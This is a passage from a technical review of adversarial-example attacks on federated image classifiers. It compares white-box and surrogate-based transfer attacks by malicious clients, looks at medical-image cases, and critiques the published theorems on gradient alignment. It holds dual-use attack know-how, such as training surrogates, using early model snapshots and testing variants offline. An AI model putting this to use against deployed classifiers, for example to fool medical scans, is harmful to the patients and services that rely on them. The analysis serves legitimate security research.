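On the first reading, the attacker could make changes about 2.6 times as large, in L2 norm, as the usual L∞ budget permits. On the second, the largest change it could make was about a third smaller than that budget permits.

The step size also limits the attack. The update that Kim and colleagues give uses signed steps, so ten steps of 0.01 can change each input value by at most 0.1 on whichever scale the model uses. That is about 25/255 for inputs from 0 to 1 and roughly 6/255 for normalised inputs. The attacker therefore could not have concentrated the change in a few bright dots, which an L2 budget alone would allow. On CIFAR-10 images, the L2 budget could not constrain the attack before the ninth step.

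The same L2 budget is also stricter on a larger image. A CelebA picture of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 numbers, so a change of length 4.5 spread evenly across them alters each by about 0.052 instead of 0.081. This may partly explain the outsider's weaker result on CelebA, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

The uncertainty matters for whether a person would notice the change, because a shift of 21/255 throughout a small photograph is much easier to see than one of 5/255. It matters less for whether the attack works on CIFAR-10, since other teams have reduced the accuracy of undefended models to about zero at 8/255.

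### Federated and central training compared

Avent and colleagues argued that a federated model is much like any other once training has ended. Li and colleagues tested this by training the same networks centrally and by federated averaging, then attacking each with full knowledge of its weights. The attack was ten steps of PGD, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet200, a larger and more realistic set of photographs. They used the basic federation described earlier, in which 10 of the 100 clients usually took part in each round.

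Models that classify unaltered images better also have more accuracy to lose under attack, so the team made two comparisons. In one, they stopped training both models early, once they reached the same accuracy on unaltered images. In the other, they trained both in full. The table shows the undefended models' accuracy in percent, with unaltered images before the arrow and images under attack after it.

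| Dataset and network | Comparison | Central training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Matched accuracy | 90.20 → 0.01 | 90.29 → 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Full training | 95.24 → 0.40 | 92.31 → 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | Matched accuracy | 75.06 → 1.24 | 75.09 → 3.68 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | Full training | 82.41 → 0.35 | 76.83 → 3.98 |
| ImageNet200, ResNet50 | Matched accuracy | 55.05 → 3.68 | 55.03 → 13.42 |
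| ImageNet200, ResNet50 | Full training | 65.79 → 8.41 | 60.59 → 15.68 |

At matched accuracy, the federated model always scores higher under attack than the central one, and Li and colleagues conclude that it is more robust. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, though, the differences are too small to matter to an attacker. On the standard test set of 10,000 images, the federated model's 0.05% is five images classified correctly under attack, and the central model's 0.01% is one. After full training the order reverses, and the central model gets 40 images right while the federated model gets two.

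The gap on ImageNet200 is large enough to take seriously. When the two models were matched for accuracy, about a quarter of the images that the federated model had classified correctly were still classified correctly after the attack, compared with about one in fifteen for the central model. The smaller budget probably explains why the attack failed on so many images for both models.

The cause of the gap is harder to determine. Li and colleagues point to the division of the data and the averaging of the updates, but they also trained the two kinds of model with different settings. The central models used momentum, which carries part of each weight update into the next, and a learning rate of 0.01, while the federated models used no momentum and a learning rate of 0.1. Either difference might affect robustness, and the comparison cannot separate them from the effect of federation. A longer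 search might also narrow the gap, because ten steps from a single starting point may miss adversarial changes that more steps or starting points could find.

Zhang and colleagues used a longer search, with 40 steps and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. On CIFAR-10, their centrally trained model had an accuracy of 94.26% and their federated one 85.81%, and both fell to zero under attack. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where the federated model started at 81.28%, and on Tiny-ImageNet, where it started at 49.79%. They describe federated models as just as fragile as centrally trained ones. That seems the better summary for undefended models at the usual budget, though it doesn't rule out the advantage that Li and colleagues found on ImageNet200 at a smaller one.

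### A newer test with a different kind of access

These white-box results date from 2022 and 2023. More recent ones point the same way. In 2026 Xiong and colleagues attacked models trained with FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that adds a penalty when a client's weights move away from the global model:

(μ/2) ‖w − w(t)‖²

Here w(t) is the current global model and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The simulated federations had 10 or 100 clients. The attacker took 100 search steps within an L∞ budget of 8/255, using the basic iterative method and three other methods built on the gradient-sign step.

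Without a defence, accuracy under attack was below 1% for two networks, VGG11 and the larger WideResNet-28-10. This held on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and with both IID and non-IID data. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, VGG11 classified 94.49% of unaltered images correctly.

The attacker in these tests computed its adversarial inputs on its own local model, not the victim's. That should make the attack harder, so a client with the victim's exact weights should do at least as well. The uniform result is a little puzzling, because the team also found that the attack works less well on models that differ more from the attacker's. Perhaps the FedProx penalty kept the models in the main tests similar, which would have given the attacker nearly white-box access.

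### Medical images

Attacks succeeded less easily in the medical experiments of Darzi and colleagues. They simulated three hospitals training together, using three clients with non-IID data, and ran 50 rounds of federated averaging with 20 local passes over the data in each round. The model was an image classifier with six convolutional layers followed by five fully connected ones. Two tests used brain scans, one with 1,437 images for meningioma and the other with 1,426 for glioma, both types of brain tumour. A third test used 2,150 images of lymph-node tissue, which the model had to classify as cancerous or not.

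The three clients trained honestly until the model converged. Each then took a turn as the attacker, with 100 test images for each task. The success rates below are averages over all three.

| Images | Accuracy before the attack | Labels changed, 20 steps | Labels changed, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 84.12% | 27.52% | 32.99% |
| Glioma | 61.84% | 51.83% | 63.77% |
| Lymph-node tissue | 77.01% | 60.98% | 82.27% |

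Going from 20 to 40 steps helped on every task but doubled the computing time. The 20-step search had evidently stopped too soon, and the 40-step search may have too. On the brain scans, with a budget of 0.03, steps of about 0.007 worked best, and larger steps did much worse.

Even so, the attack's 33% success rate on meningioma is far below the near-total success of attacks on the CIFAR-10 models. This may be partly because the attacker's model differed slightly from its victims'. The training procedure includes differential privacy, which limits the size of each client's update and adds random noise to protect the data. Darzi and colleagues report that with this protection the attack succeeded less often on the honest clients than on the attacker itself. They don't consider the protection reliable, and the noise can also make the model less accurate on ordinary scans.

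They also argue that medical images should be easier to attack than everyday photographs, because they vary less and small changes in texture can confuse a classifier. Their results can't show whether this is true, since they attacked no everyday photographs under the same conditions. The tissue images were clearly easier to attack than the meningioma scans, so how easy the attack is depends on the type of medical image.

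Darzi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's label changes, whether or not the original label was right, so the percentages in the table don't measure a fall in accuracy. With two possible labels, changing a wrong label makes it right. On the tissue images, the attack changed 82% of the labels, although the model had been right on only 77% of its test images. If the attacked images were typical, at least 5% of them must have gone from wrong to right. A fraudster who wants a healthy scan labelled as a tumour would need to know how often the attack gives healthy scans that label, which the overall rate of changed labels doesn't show.

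## Searching with a substitute trained on the attacker's own data

Every search described so far needs gradients from a model that the attacker can read. If the operator keeps the final weights hidden, a participant can train a substitute on its own data, search for adversarial inputs against it, and hope that the global model makes the same mistakes. Li and colleagues measured how often this works and how much of the federation's data the attacker needs.

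### The procedure

In their attack, M of a federation's N clients belong to the attacker.

1. All N clients train the global model by federated averaging. The attacker's clients follow the rules, so the model learns from their data as it does from everyone else's.
2. When training ends, the attacker pools the clean data of its M clients.
3. It trains a new network on the pooled data, all in one place. This network is the surrogate, with weights v.
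4. For an input x with correct label y, it runs PGD on the surrogate, looking for the change d that maximises L(v, x + d, y) within the budget.
5. It gives x + d to the hidden global model, which has weights w.

The global weights w are not used until the last step, but the surrogate can still be useful if it gives the right direction of change for most input values. In the linear cat-and-dog example, an attacker who knew the sign of every weight could lower a cat's score by 1.25. If all the weights are equally large and the surrogate gets three quarters of the signs right, the wrong changes cancel a third of the right ones, and the score falls by about 0.63. That is enough to make the model classify a cat that scored 0.4 as a dog, but not one that scored 1.0.

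### What the transfer rate counts

Li and colleagues sort the test inputs into four overlapping sets:

- S₁: the surrogate classifies the original correctly.
- S₂: the surrogate misclassifies the altered version.
- S₃: the victim's model classifies the original correctly.
- S₄: the victim's model misclassifies the altered version.

The transfer rate is then

|S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃ ∩ S₄| / |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃|

where the bars stand for the number of inputs in a set. It differs from the drop in the victim's accuracy, which depends on every test input.

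Suppose there are 1,000 test pictures. The victim's model classifies 900 correctly. The surrogate, trained on less data, classifies only 600 correctly, and the search alters each of those 600 so that the surrogate misclassifies it. The victim's model classifies 560 of the 600 originals correctly, but it misclassifies the altered versions of 280 of those 560. The transfer rate is 280/560, or 50%.

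Accuracy also depends on the other pictures. Suppose the altered versions also fool the victim's model on 100 of the remaining 340 pictures that it had classified correctly, and that it still gets wrong the 100 it had wrong at the start. It now classifies 520 pictures correctly, so its accuracy has fallen 38 points, from 90% to 52%.

A poor surrogate can therefore have a decent transfer rate measured on very few pictures. If it classified only 60 pictures correctly and half of them transferred, the rate would still be 50%. The rate also counts any wrong answer from the victim's model as a success, so it overstates the chances of an attacker who needs a particular label.

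Finally, the figure is a share of inputs, not of clients. All the clients in this experiment run the same global model, so an altered picture that fools one of them fools them all.

### Results with a few clients' data

Li and colleagues reused the federation, networks and ten-step search (L∞ budget 8/255) from their white-box comparison on CIFAR-10. They again stopped training early, at about 90% accuracy for ResNet50 and 75% for the small network. Each of the 100 clients had 500 images, about 50 per class.

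They then picked clients at random to play the attacker. For ResNet50 they report these transfer rates:

| Attacker's clients | Images | Plain surrogate | With augmentation and pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 500 | 2.49% | about 36% |
| 2 of 100 | 1,000 | about 3% | about 48% |
| 7 of 100 | 3,500 | not stated | over 80% |
| 10 of 100 | 5,000 | 57.69% | over 80% |
| 20 of 100 | 10,000 | about 90% | not stated |
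| 30 of 100 | 15,000 | 83.91% | not stated |
| All 100 | 50,000 | about 70% | not stated |

A plain surrogate trained on one client's images is nearly useless for the attack. With ten clients' images, the attack succeeds more than half the time, and with twenty the success rate reaches 90%. The small network is harder to attack this way. A surrogate trained on twenty clients' data gives a transfer rate of about 50%, and one trained on the whole training set gives only 56.59%.

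Two standard techniques help most when data are scarce. Augmentation makes extra training pictures by distorting the existing ones, and Li and colleagues used AutoAugment, a ready-made recipe for it. Pretraining means that the surrogate starts from weights already trained on something else, in this case ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Together they raised the rate for a single client from about 3% to 36%. (Li and colleagues also write that one client or more can exceed 40%, but by their own figures that takes two.)

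A stronger search also raises the transfer rate. AutoAttack, which runs several attack methods in turn, reached a rate above 80% with three clients' data and 85% with ten. The skip attack, which favours gradients that flow through the shortcut connections in networks like ResNet50, needed ten clients to pass 80%. The abstract reports the three-client result as over 80% with 3% of the data. However, the introduction gives 81% and 85% in the same sentence as 5% and 7% of clients, so the exact share behind the abstract's figure is a little uncertain.

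In smaller federations, each client holds more of the data, so a single malicious client achieves a higher rate. With ten clients, one malicious client achieved a rate of over 60% and two achieved 90%. With thirty clients, three malicious ones achieved over 70% and five achieved 90%. In both federations, reaching 90% took between a sixth and a fifth of the data. The number of clients the attacker controls seems to matter mainly because each one adds more pictures.

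### Why more data first helps and then hurts

The ResNet50 surrogate got worse once it had more than about twenty clients' data, even though more data should make it a better classifier. Li and colleagues suggest that a surrogate trained on few pictures is inaccurate and draws its boundaries between classes in different places from the global model, so more data initially bring the two closer together. Once the surrogate is about as accurate as the global model, they suggest, the remaining difference comes from how the two were trained, one centrally and the other by federated averaging, and more data can't remove it.

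They tested this by splitting the attacker's data among simulated clients and training the surrogate by federated averaging too. Its transfer rate was slightly higher when the attacker had few clients' data, and with more data it kept rising to 99% rather than falling. The attacker doesn't need to reproduce the original division of the data. Four repetitions with matching and non-matching divisions showed no statistically significant difference (p = 0.393), though so few could easily miss a small one.

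The 99% figure comes from the case where the attacker has all or nearly all of the federation's data. It supports the explanation, but it doesn't show how well an attacker with limited data would do.

The explanation also leaves something out. Li and colleagues trained surrogates of both kinds on the full training set and tried each against victims of both kinds. These are the transfer rates in percent:

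| Surrogate and victim | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-10, small network | ImageNet200, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central surrogate, federated victim | 71.94 | 56.59 | 54.00 |
| Federated surrogate, federated victim | 99.83 | 76.32 | 95.60 |
| Central surrogate, central victim | 91.48 | 68.19 | 83.13 |
| Federated surrogate, central victim | 97.67 | 71.84 | 86.74 |

The federated surrogate did better than the central one against both federated and central victims, on every dataset and network. A mismatch in training can't fully explain this, because it would make a central surrogate the best choice against a central victim. Something about federated models, or the settings used to train them, seems to make them good surrogates in general.

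One possible explanation for the downturn is that the surrogate becomes less smooth, meaning that its gradient changes more over short distances. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), a study of transfer outside federated learning, finds that a surrogate's success depends strongly on its smoothness and its similarity to the victim's model. Smoothness matters more as the budget grows. A surrogate trained on more data might become more similar to the victim's model but less smooth. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) proposes deliberately cutting the surrogate's training short. Li and colleagues did not measure their surrogates' smoothness, so this explanation remains a guess.

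### When the attacker knows less

An attacker may not know which network the victim runs. Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 victim with a surrogate built on VGG16, an older and simpler design, and also tried the reverse. The success rates followed a similar pattern as the attacker's share of the data grew. So the attacker does not have to guess the design correctly, although a wrong guess may make some attacks fail.

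They also considered clients that take part in only some of the training, and simulated this by attacking the global model at several stages between epochs 40 and 200. The pattern was again similar. But the test is indirect, because it shows that the attack works on earlier and later versions of the model, but not whether data the model saw only in early rounds are still as useful at the end.

In tests, a surrogate trained on a participant's data worked better than one trained on an outsider's fresh examples. The tests covered three outsiders, one with an even sample and two with skewed ones. Li and colleagues add that a real outsider would struggle to assemble such a sample, because nobody sees the whole federation's data.

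The failure of the surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 is harder to interpret. The transfer rate covers only pictures that the surrogate first labels correctly, and a model trained with CIFAR-100's hundred labels cannot directly assign one of CIFAR-10's ten labels. Li and colleagues do not explain how they matched the two sets of labels. The result fits the idea that loosely related data are not enough on their own, but it is weak evidence of how closely related the data would have to be.

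### Asking the victim's model for labels

An attacker that can't read the global model may still be able to query it. Li and colleagues compared their attack with one in which the attacker sends its own unaltered pictures to the victim's model and trains the surrogate on the answers instead of the correct labels. The surrogate then learns to imitate the victim's model, including its mistakes. Labeling one client's data this way takes 500 requests, and labeling ten clients' data takes 5,000.

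The imitation did slightly better than the plain surrogate and kept improving past twenty clients, where the plain surrogate began to do worse. The federated surrogate outperformed the imitation throughout and required no queries. Li and colleagues argue that queries are impractical because services charge for them or watch for suspicious ones.

That argument is weaker for a model inside an app. A phone owner who can't extract the weights can still run the app as often as the phone allows, without paying anyone or appearing in a server's logs. The attacker also has a better use for queries than labelling training pictures. It could make a batch of adversarial inputs on its surrogate, try them on its own copy of the app, and send out only those that work. At a transfer rate of 36% it would need about three tries per success, and at 2.49% about forty. Both estimates are rough, because they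 assume inputs like those used to measure the transfer rate, but they are far below 500.

The comparison also leaves out the better-known query attacks, which adjust a single input step by step according to the victim model's outputs. It therefore can't establish that surrogates beat queries in general, only that the victim's labels add little to a surrogate that already has correct labels. Li and colleagues expect that combining surrogates with queries would work better than either alone, but leave this to later work.

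### How far to trust the headline

"Over 80% with 3% of the data" is a fair report of one experiment, but several features of that experiment favour the attacker.

The even split matters most because it gives three clients together 1,500 pictures covering all ten classes, whereas three real clients might have no pictures of ships. Li and colleagues later varied how skewed the clients' data were, but mostly with a surrogate trained centrally on the full dataset. Those experiments show how skew affects the victim's model, but not how it affects an attacker who has only a skewed share of the data.

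The jump from 3% to 36% for a single client does not measure how much honest participation helps an attacker, because pretraining brings in outside data. ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, birds, trucks and ships, and anyone can download a model trained on it. Measuring that help would require giving an outsider the same pretrained network, the same augmentation and 500 fresh pictures, and comparing the outsider's result with the client's. Li and colleagues report no such test.

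Outside data are still a realistic advantage, and in some federations a public model could help the attacker much more. Many developers start from a public pretrained model and fine-tune it, or train it further on their own task. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) studies an attacker who has the public model and some test images but knows neither the fine-tuned weights nor the data used for fine-tuning. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), the attacker doesn't know the later task either and wants the model to give a chosen answer. If a federation fine-tunes a public model, every outsider has access to a model related to the global model before training begins. Li and colleagues did not test this case, since only the surrogate was pretrained in their main experiments.

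The number of clients also matters. Without outside help, one client in a hundred is close to harmless at 2.49%, and even with help it takes seven to ten to pass 80%. A tenth of the data would be one hospital in a federation of ten, but 850,000 phones among the 8.5 million that contributed to Gboard's Japanese model. Xiong and colleagues complain that poisoning studies assume too many malicious clients, and the same complaint applies to the best results here. It isn't clear whether the attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of pictures, because the total was always 50,000 and the two rose together.

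Five hundred pictures may be enough for some surrogates. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) describes attackers who have no access to the victim's weights or outputs and train their substitutes to reconstruct pictures instead of classifying them. More pictures gave better results on ImageNet, but the method worked reasonably well with ten, or even two. The study measured the victims' accuracy rather than the transfer rate, so its results can't be compared directly with the 2.49%. Still, they suggest that the figure reflects how Li and colleagues trained their plain surrogate as much as the size of one client's dataset.

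An old copy of the global model is much more useful to an attacker than one client's data. In an appendix, Li and colleagues report searching on unfinished versions of a model that reached 90% accuracy after about 75 epochs. A copy from epoch 20 had a transfer rate of 89.98%, and one from epoch 60 had 94.66%. Both rates are higher than the plain surrogate's with thirty clients' data. These numbers should be read with caution, because the same comparison lists 91.48% for a white-box attack, which uses the victim's exact weights and so should score 100% by definition. The 91.48% is also the rate between two separately trained central models, so it may be mislabelled. Even so, the gap between 90% and 2.49% is wide enough that even a large error would not close it. A client that saved one early snapshot would probably do better to search on that than to train a surrogate.

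Li and colleagues found the same general trends on CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet200, but no one seems to have independently replicated their findings as of late 2026. The closest recent work is the 2026 study by Xiong and colleagues, but its attacker has a local model that starts each round from the global weights and trains for only one to three passes over the client's data. The local model is therefore similar to the victim's, which probably explains why a single client did so much better in that study than a lone client with a plain surrogate did in Li and colleagues' study.

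## Why an adversarial input works on one client's model and fails on another's

An attacker who uses the victim's exact weights to search for an adversarial input nearly always succeeds against an ordinary image classifier, while one who trains a plain surrogate model on a hundredth of the data rarely does. Many federations fall between these cases because their clients' models are related but not identical. Whether the attack works depends mostly on whether the input changes that raise the loss on the attacker's model also raise it on the victim's.

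### Gradients that point the same way

For a small change d, the victim's loss follows roughly a straight line:

L(w, x + d, y) ≈ L(w, x, y) + d · g_w

Here g_w is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The attacker doesn't know g_w, so it uses g_v, the gradient on its surrogate. With an L2 budget, the best single step on the surrogate is ε g_v / ‖g_v‖. On the victim's model, this step raises the loss by about

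ε (g_v · g_w) / ‖g_v‖ = ε ‖g_w‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this formula. If the attacker has the victim's own weights, θ is zero and the rise is ε ‖g_w‖, so the cosine is the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. At a right angle the attack does nothing, and at a wider angle it lowers the victim's loss.

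Transfer also depends on the size of the victim's gradient, because a model whose loss reacts strongly to small input changes is easier to attack from any surrogate partly aligned with it. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the amount the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker trained it on a different sample of the same kind of data. If it would change a lot, the attacker's search may find an input that has a high loss only on that surrogate. In tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, they found that simpler models typically make better surrogates because their losses are more stable. A client attacking with a model trained on only 500 images probably has an unstable surrogate, since a different 500 might have produced quite a different model.

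With an L∞ budget, the attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of g_v. The victim's loss then rises by about

ε Σᵢ sign(g_v,i) g_w,i

The attacker's change to an input value raises the victim's loss if the two models' gradients have the same sign there, and lowers it if the signs differ. A difference in sign has little effect where the victim's gradient is small.

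### A second cat-and-dog classifier

In the linear example, a surrogate with three quarters of the signs right could not fool the victim's model on a cat that scored 1.0. To see how much agreement the attacker needs, keep the equally large weights and the budget of 8/255, and let a be the share of signs on which the two models agree. The victim's score falls by

1.25 × (a − (1 − a)) = 1.25 × (2a − 1)

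| Signs that agree | Fall in the victim's score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1.00 | just below 0 |
| 100% | 1.25 | −0.25 |

At 80% agreement, the victim's model still classifies the picture as a cat. To change that classification, the attacker needs either about 90% agreement or a perturbation budget of nearly 11/255.

Because the weights all have the same magnitude, 2a − 1 is also the cosine between the gradients. At 80% agreement the cosine is 0.6, so the attack keeps 60% of its white-box effect but still fails on this picture. It would succeed on a cat picture that scored 0.5. So how often attacks transfer depends on both how well the gradients align and how close the inputs are to the victim's decision boundary.

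### Why misaligned gradients are not enough

The formula describes one small step, but a neural network's gradient changes as the input moves. *TRS* (2021), a study of how to build groups of models that don't share weaknesses, points out that two models can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere while their decision boundaries lie very close together. An input that crosses one boundary may then also cross the other. Ruling this out requires smooth models, whose gradients change slowly.

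For attacks that aim at a particular wrong label, *TRS* proves an upper limit on the probability of transfer:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on unaltered inputs, and ℓ is the lowest loss either model has on the attacker's label for any unaltered input. B is the largest gradient, S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input, and β measures how fast the gradients can change. The limit holds only while the denominator is positive. A low S helps, but a large β or B can still make the limit useless.

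An experiment on CIFAR-10 in *TRS* supports the need for smoothness. Three networks that voted together, trained to push their gradients towards right angles to each other, had 0.0% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.01. When the training also encouraged smoothness, accuracy was 50.5%. This was a white-box attack on the whole group, so it tests the idea behind the theorem more than it tests transfer between two clients.

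### Clients with separate or personalised models

Kim and colleagues ran their attack on clients that trained alone and on clients with personalised models, as well as under plain federated averaging. Their personalised method, FedEM, trains three shared models and gives each client its own mixture of them:

h_c = π_c,1 h₁ + π_c,2 h₂ + π_c,3 h₃

The proportions π depend on the client's data, so clients with similar data get similar predictors. These are the accuracies for the two kinds of training:

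| Dataset | Training | Unaltered inputs | Another client's attack | Outsider's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Separate | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Personalised | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Separate | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Personalised | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | Separate | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| CelebA | Personalised | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Fake News | Separate | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
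| Fake News | Personalised | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack had little effect on separately trained models, lowering their accuracy from 38% to 33%, but these models were poor to begin with. A model is unlikely to score higher under attack than on ordinary pictures, so 33% is close to the best possible result for them. If attacks are rare, someone choosing a classifier might still prefer one that scores 93% on ordinary pictures and zero under attack. The personalised models were much more accurate than the separately trained ones on ordinary pictures, but lost most of that accuracy under attack.

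Results on the other datasets are mixed. Separately trained models kept more than half their accuracy on CelebA, but less than a third on Fake News and about a seventh on CIFAR-100. Separate training is evidently not enough to stop transfer on every task.

The columns are also hard to compare, because Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered inputs with the victim's own data but made the altered inputs from the attacker's data. When clients hold skewed data, the victim's model may do badly even on the attacker's unaltered pictures. Unfamiliar pictures could therefore account for part of the fall in accuracy from 0.76 to 0.13, or from 0.29 to 0.04. Measuring the victim's accuracy on the attacker's unaltered pictures, or reporting a transfer rate, would have settled this.

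### How far apart the boundaries are

To compare the models directly, Kim and colleagues used a measure called inter-boundary distance. Start at an input x that both models classify correctly and move in a fixed direction u. Let N(h) be the distance at which model h first changes its answer. The inter-boundary distance between models h and h′ is

|N(h) − N(h′)|

In the linear example, the attacker's model changes its answer once the input has moved an L2 distance of 1.39 along that model's gradient. With 80% sign agreement, the victim's model changes its answer only after the input has moved 2.31 in the same direction. The inter-boundary distance is 0.92, so an attacker who stops just past their own model's boundary has covered 60% of the distance to the victim's.

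On CIFAR-10, the average distance between two clients' models, measured in the direction of adversarial inputs, was 0 when the clients had the same model, 4.48 when their models were personalised and 24.0 when their models were trained separately. The attack could change an input by an L2 distance of at most 4.5. If the two measures use the same scale, the average distance between separately trained models was more than five times the attack's limit, while the average between personalised models was about equal to it. The distances between personalised models varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.81, larger than their average.

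Gradient alignment ranked the three kinds of training in the same order. Kim and colleagues report it on a scale where 0 means the gradients match, and obtained 0 for the shared model, 0.78 for personalised models and 1.31 for separate ones. Identical gradients have a cosine of 1, so these numbers are not cosines and can't go directly into the formula above. They still support the formula's main prediction, because the attack worked less well on CIFAR-10 as the gradients became less aligned. But with only three kinds of training, many other differences between the models would fit the same ranking.

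### Several clients working together

Attackers can partly make up for poor alignment by pooling their models. Suppose several clients each have a linear model that agrees with the victim's on 80% of the signs, and that the models' mistakes are independent. If three models vote on which way to move each value, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, which is not quite enough to fool the victim's model on the cat picture. Five models raise that to 94%, which is enough. Real clients' models share many of their mistakes, so pooling them would help less.

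Kim and colleagues sorted the classes into three groups and tested up to three colluding clients, each with data from a different group. The clients computed separate changes to the same input and averaged them. Against personalised models, the attack succeeded more often as more clients joined.

Instead of averaging, colluding clients could send several versions and hope that one works. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, give an idea of how much this might help. They trained 60 models to recognise manipulated pictures of faces, then attacked each one with adversarial pictures made on the others, using an L∞ budget of 8/255. On average, a single source model fooled the target on 7% of pictures with AutoAttack and on 20% with a version of Carlini and Wagner's method. At least one source model fooled the target with at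 least one of the two attacks on 64% of pictures, even though the team had excluded sources with the target's network design or all of its manipulated training images.

The 64% figure applies only if the attacker can try every version or already knows which will work. A mail user and a few accomplices might be able to send a dozen variants of an advertisement. A fraudster who can submit only one scan has to choose one version, so the average for a single source is the better guide.

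### More clients, more skew, wider averaging

Li and colleagues tested which features of federated training make the global model harder to attack from a surrogate. They trained many global models, changing one feature at a time, and measured the transfer rate. In most of these tests, the surrogate was a central model trained on the full dataset.

The table gives rank correlations between each feature and the transfer rate on CIFAR-10. A value of 1 means the two always rise together, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

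| Feature that increases | ResNet50 | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients sharing the data | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| Similarity of class mixes (Dirichlet α) | 0.59 | 0.07, not significant |
| Classes per client, 10 clients | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Inequality in the size of clients' datasets | −0.44 | 0.05, not significant |
| Clients averaged per round | −0.79 | −0.83 |

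Transfer generally fell when Li and colleagues spread the data over more clients, made the clients' data more skewed or averaged more clients in each round. The averaging result is the most consistent, as it also appeared with a surrogate trained on 30 clients' data and with three other aggregation methods meant to resist malicious clients. The evidence on skew is weaker, because two of the tests showed no trend on the small network. Rank correlations give only the direction and consistency of a trend, so a strong correlation could come from a drop of a few percentage points.

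These results are hard to interpret because all the surrogates were trained centrally. The trends may only mean that a global model becomes less like a centrally trained one as its training becomes more federated. The near-perfect transfer from a surrogate trained by federated averaging is consistent with this explanation. Li and colleagues advise operators to select more clients per round. That would probably hinder an attacker with a centrally trained surrogate, but they did not test it against an attacker who also averages more clients when training the surrogate.

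### Can a theorem explain the difference?

Li and colleagues support their experiments with a lower limit on the cosine between the two models' gradients. They assume a simple model in which the input gradient points along the weights, so that the cosine between gradients equals the cosine between weights. Leaving some constants unexpanded, the theorem is

expected cosine ≥ a(γ + T − 1) / (4κ(B + C) + b)

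with B = Σₖ pₖ²σₖ² + 6λΓ + 8(E − 1)²G² and C = 4E²G² / K

T is the total number of training steps, E is the number of local steps between averages, and K is the number of clients per round. Γ measures how much the clients' data differ, σₖ measures the noise in client k's gradients, and G is an upper bound on the size of the gradients. The other letters are constants that depend on the loss and the starting point.

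More skewed data increase Γ, which lowers the limit. Li and colleagues represent central training by setting E and K to 1, which usually gives a higher limit than federated training with many local steps. They conclude that attacks from a central surrogate transfer less well to a federated model than to a central one.

That doesn't follow, because the true value can be anywhere at or above a lower limit. If the limits were 0.2 for a federated victim and 0.5 for a central one, the actual cosines could still be 0.8 and 0.6. A proof would need an upper limit for the federated model below the lower limit for the central one. The theorem in *TRS* has an upper limit of the right kind, but applying it would require knowing the highest cosine at any input, which is hard to establish for a real network.

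A more basic problem is that the theorem's lower bound on the cosine grows without limit as T increases. A cosine can never exceed 1, so the theorem must be false after enough training. The error seems to come from a step in the proof that assumes the gap between the model's loss and the best possible loss is at least ‖θ′‖ ‖θ*‖, the product of the lengths of the two weight vectors. That assumption fails as training approaches the best weights, because the gap shrinks to zero while the product does not.

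The formula also conflicts with the experiments on averaging. Increasing K makes C smaller, which raises the limit, but averaging more clients reduced transfer in the experiments. Li and colleagues explain the effect of averaging with a separate result, that averaging the outputs of n independently trained models reduces the part of the squared error caused by differences in training data to 1/n of its size. But federated averaging combines weights instead of outputs, and the clients are not independent because they start each round from the same model. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than either theorem.

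### From class mixes to losses

Xiong and colleagues study a different situation, in which the attacker and the victim each have a local version of the global model. They measure transfer by the difference between the losses of the two models on the same adversarial input x′. Their Theorem 1 limits this difference in terms of how much the two clients' class mixes differ. The argument goes as follows:

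1. Assume, as in the earlier inequality for former clients, that the difference in loss is at most ι ‖w_A − w_V‖, where w_A and w_V are the attacker's and victim's weights.
2. Both clients start the round from the same global weights, so the distance between them is zero.
3. In each local step, a client follows the average gradient of each class, weighted by that class's share of its data. The FedProx penalty also pulls it back towards the global weights.
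4. If the clients have different shares of a class, they follow different gradients and move apart. The gradients also differ because the weights already do.

Let P be the total difference between the class shares:

P = Σ_c |p_V(c) − p_A(c)|

If half the attacker's pictures are cars and half are trucks, while the victim has 80% cars and 20% trucks, P is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Writing D_s for the distance between the weights after s local steps, the argument gives

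D_s ≤ b D_(s−1) + η P G_(s−1), with b = 1 − ημ + ηγ

where η is the size of a training step, μ is the strength of the FedProx penalty, γ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and G_(s−1) is the largest class gradient on the attacker's model before step s. Applying this m times from a distance of zero gives

difference in loss ≤ ι η P (G_(m−1) + b G_(m−2) + … + b^(m−1) G_0)

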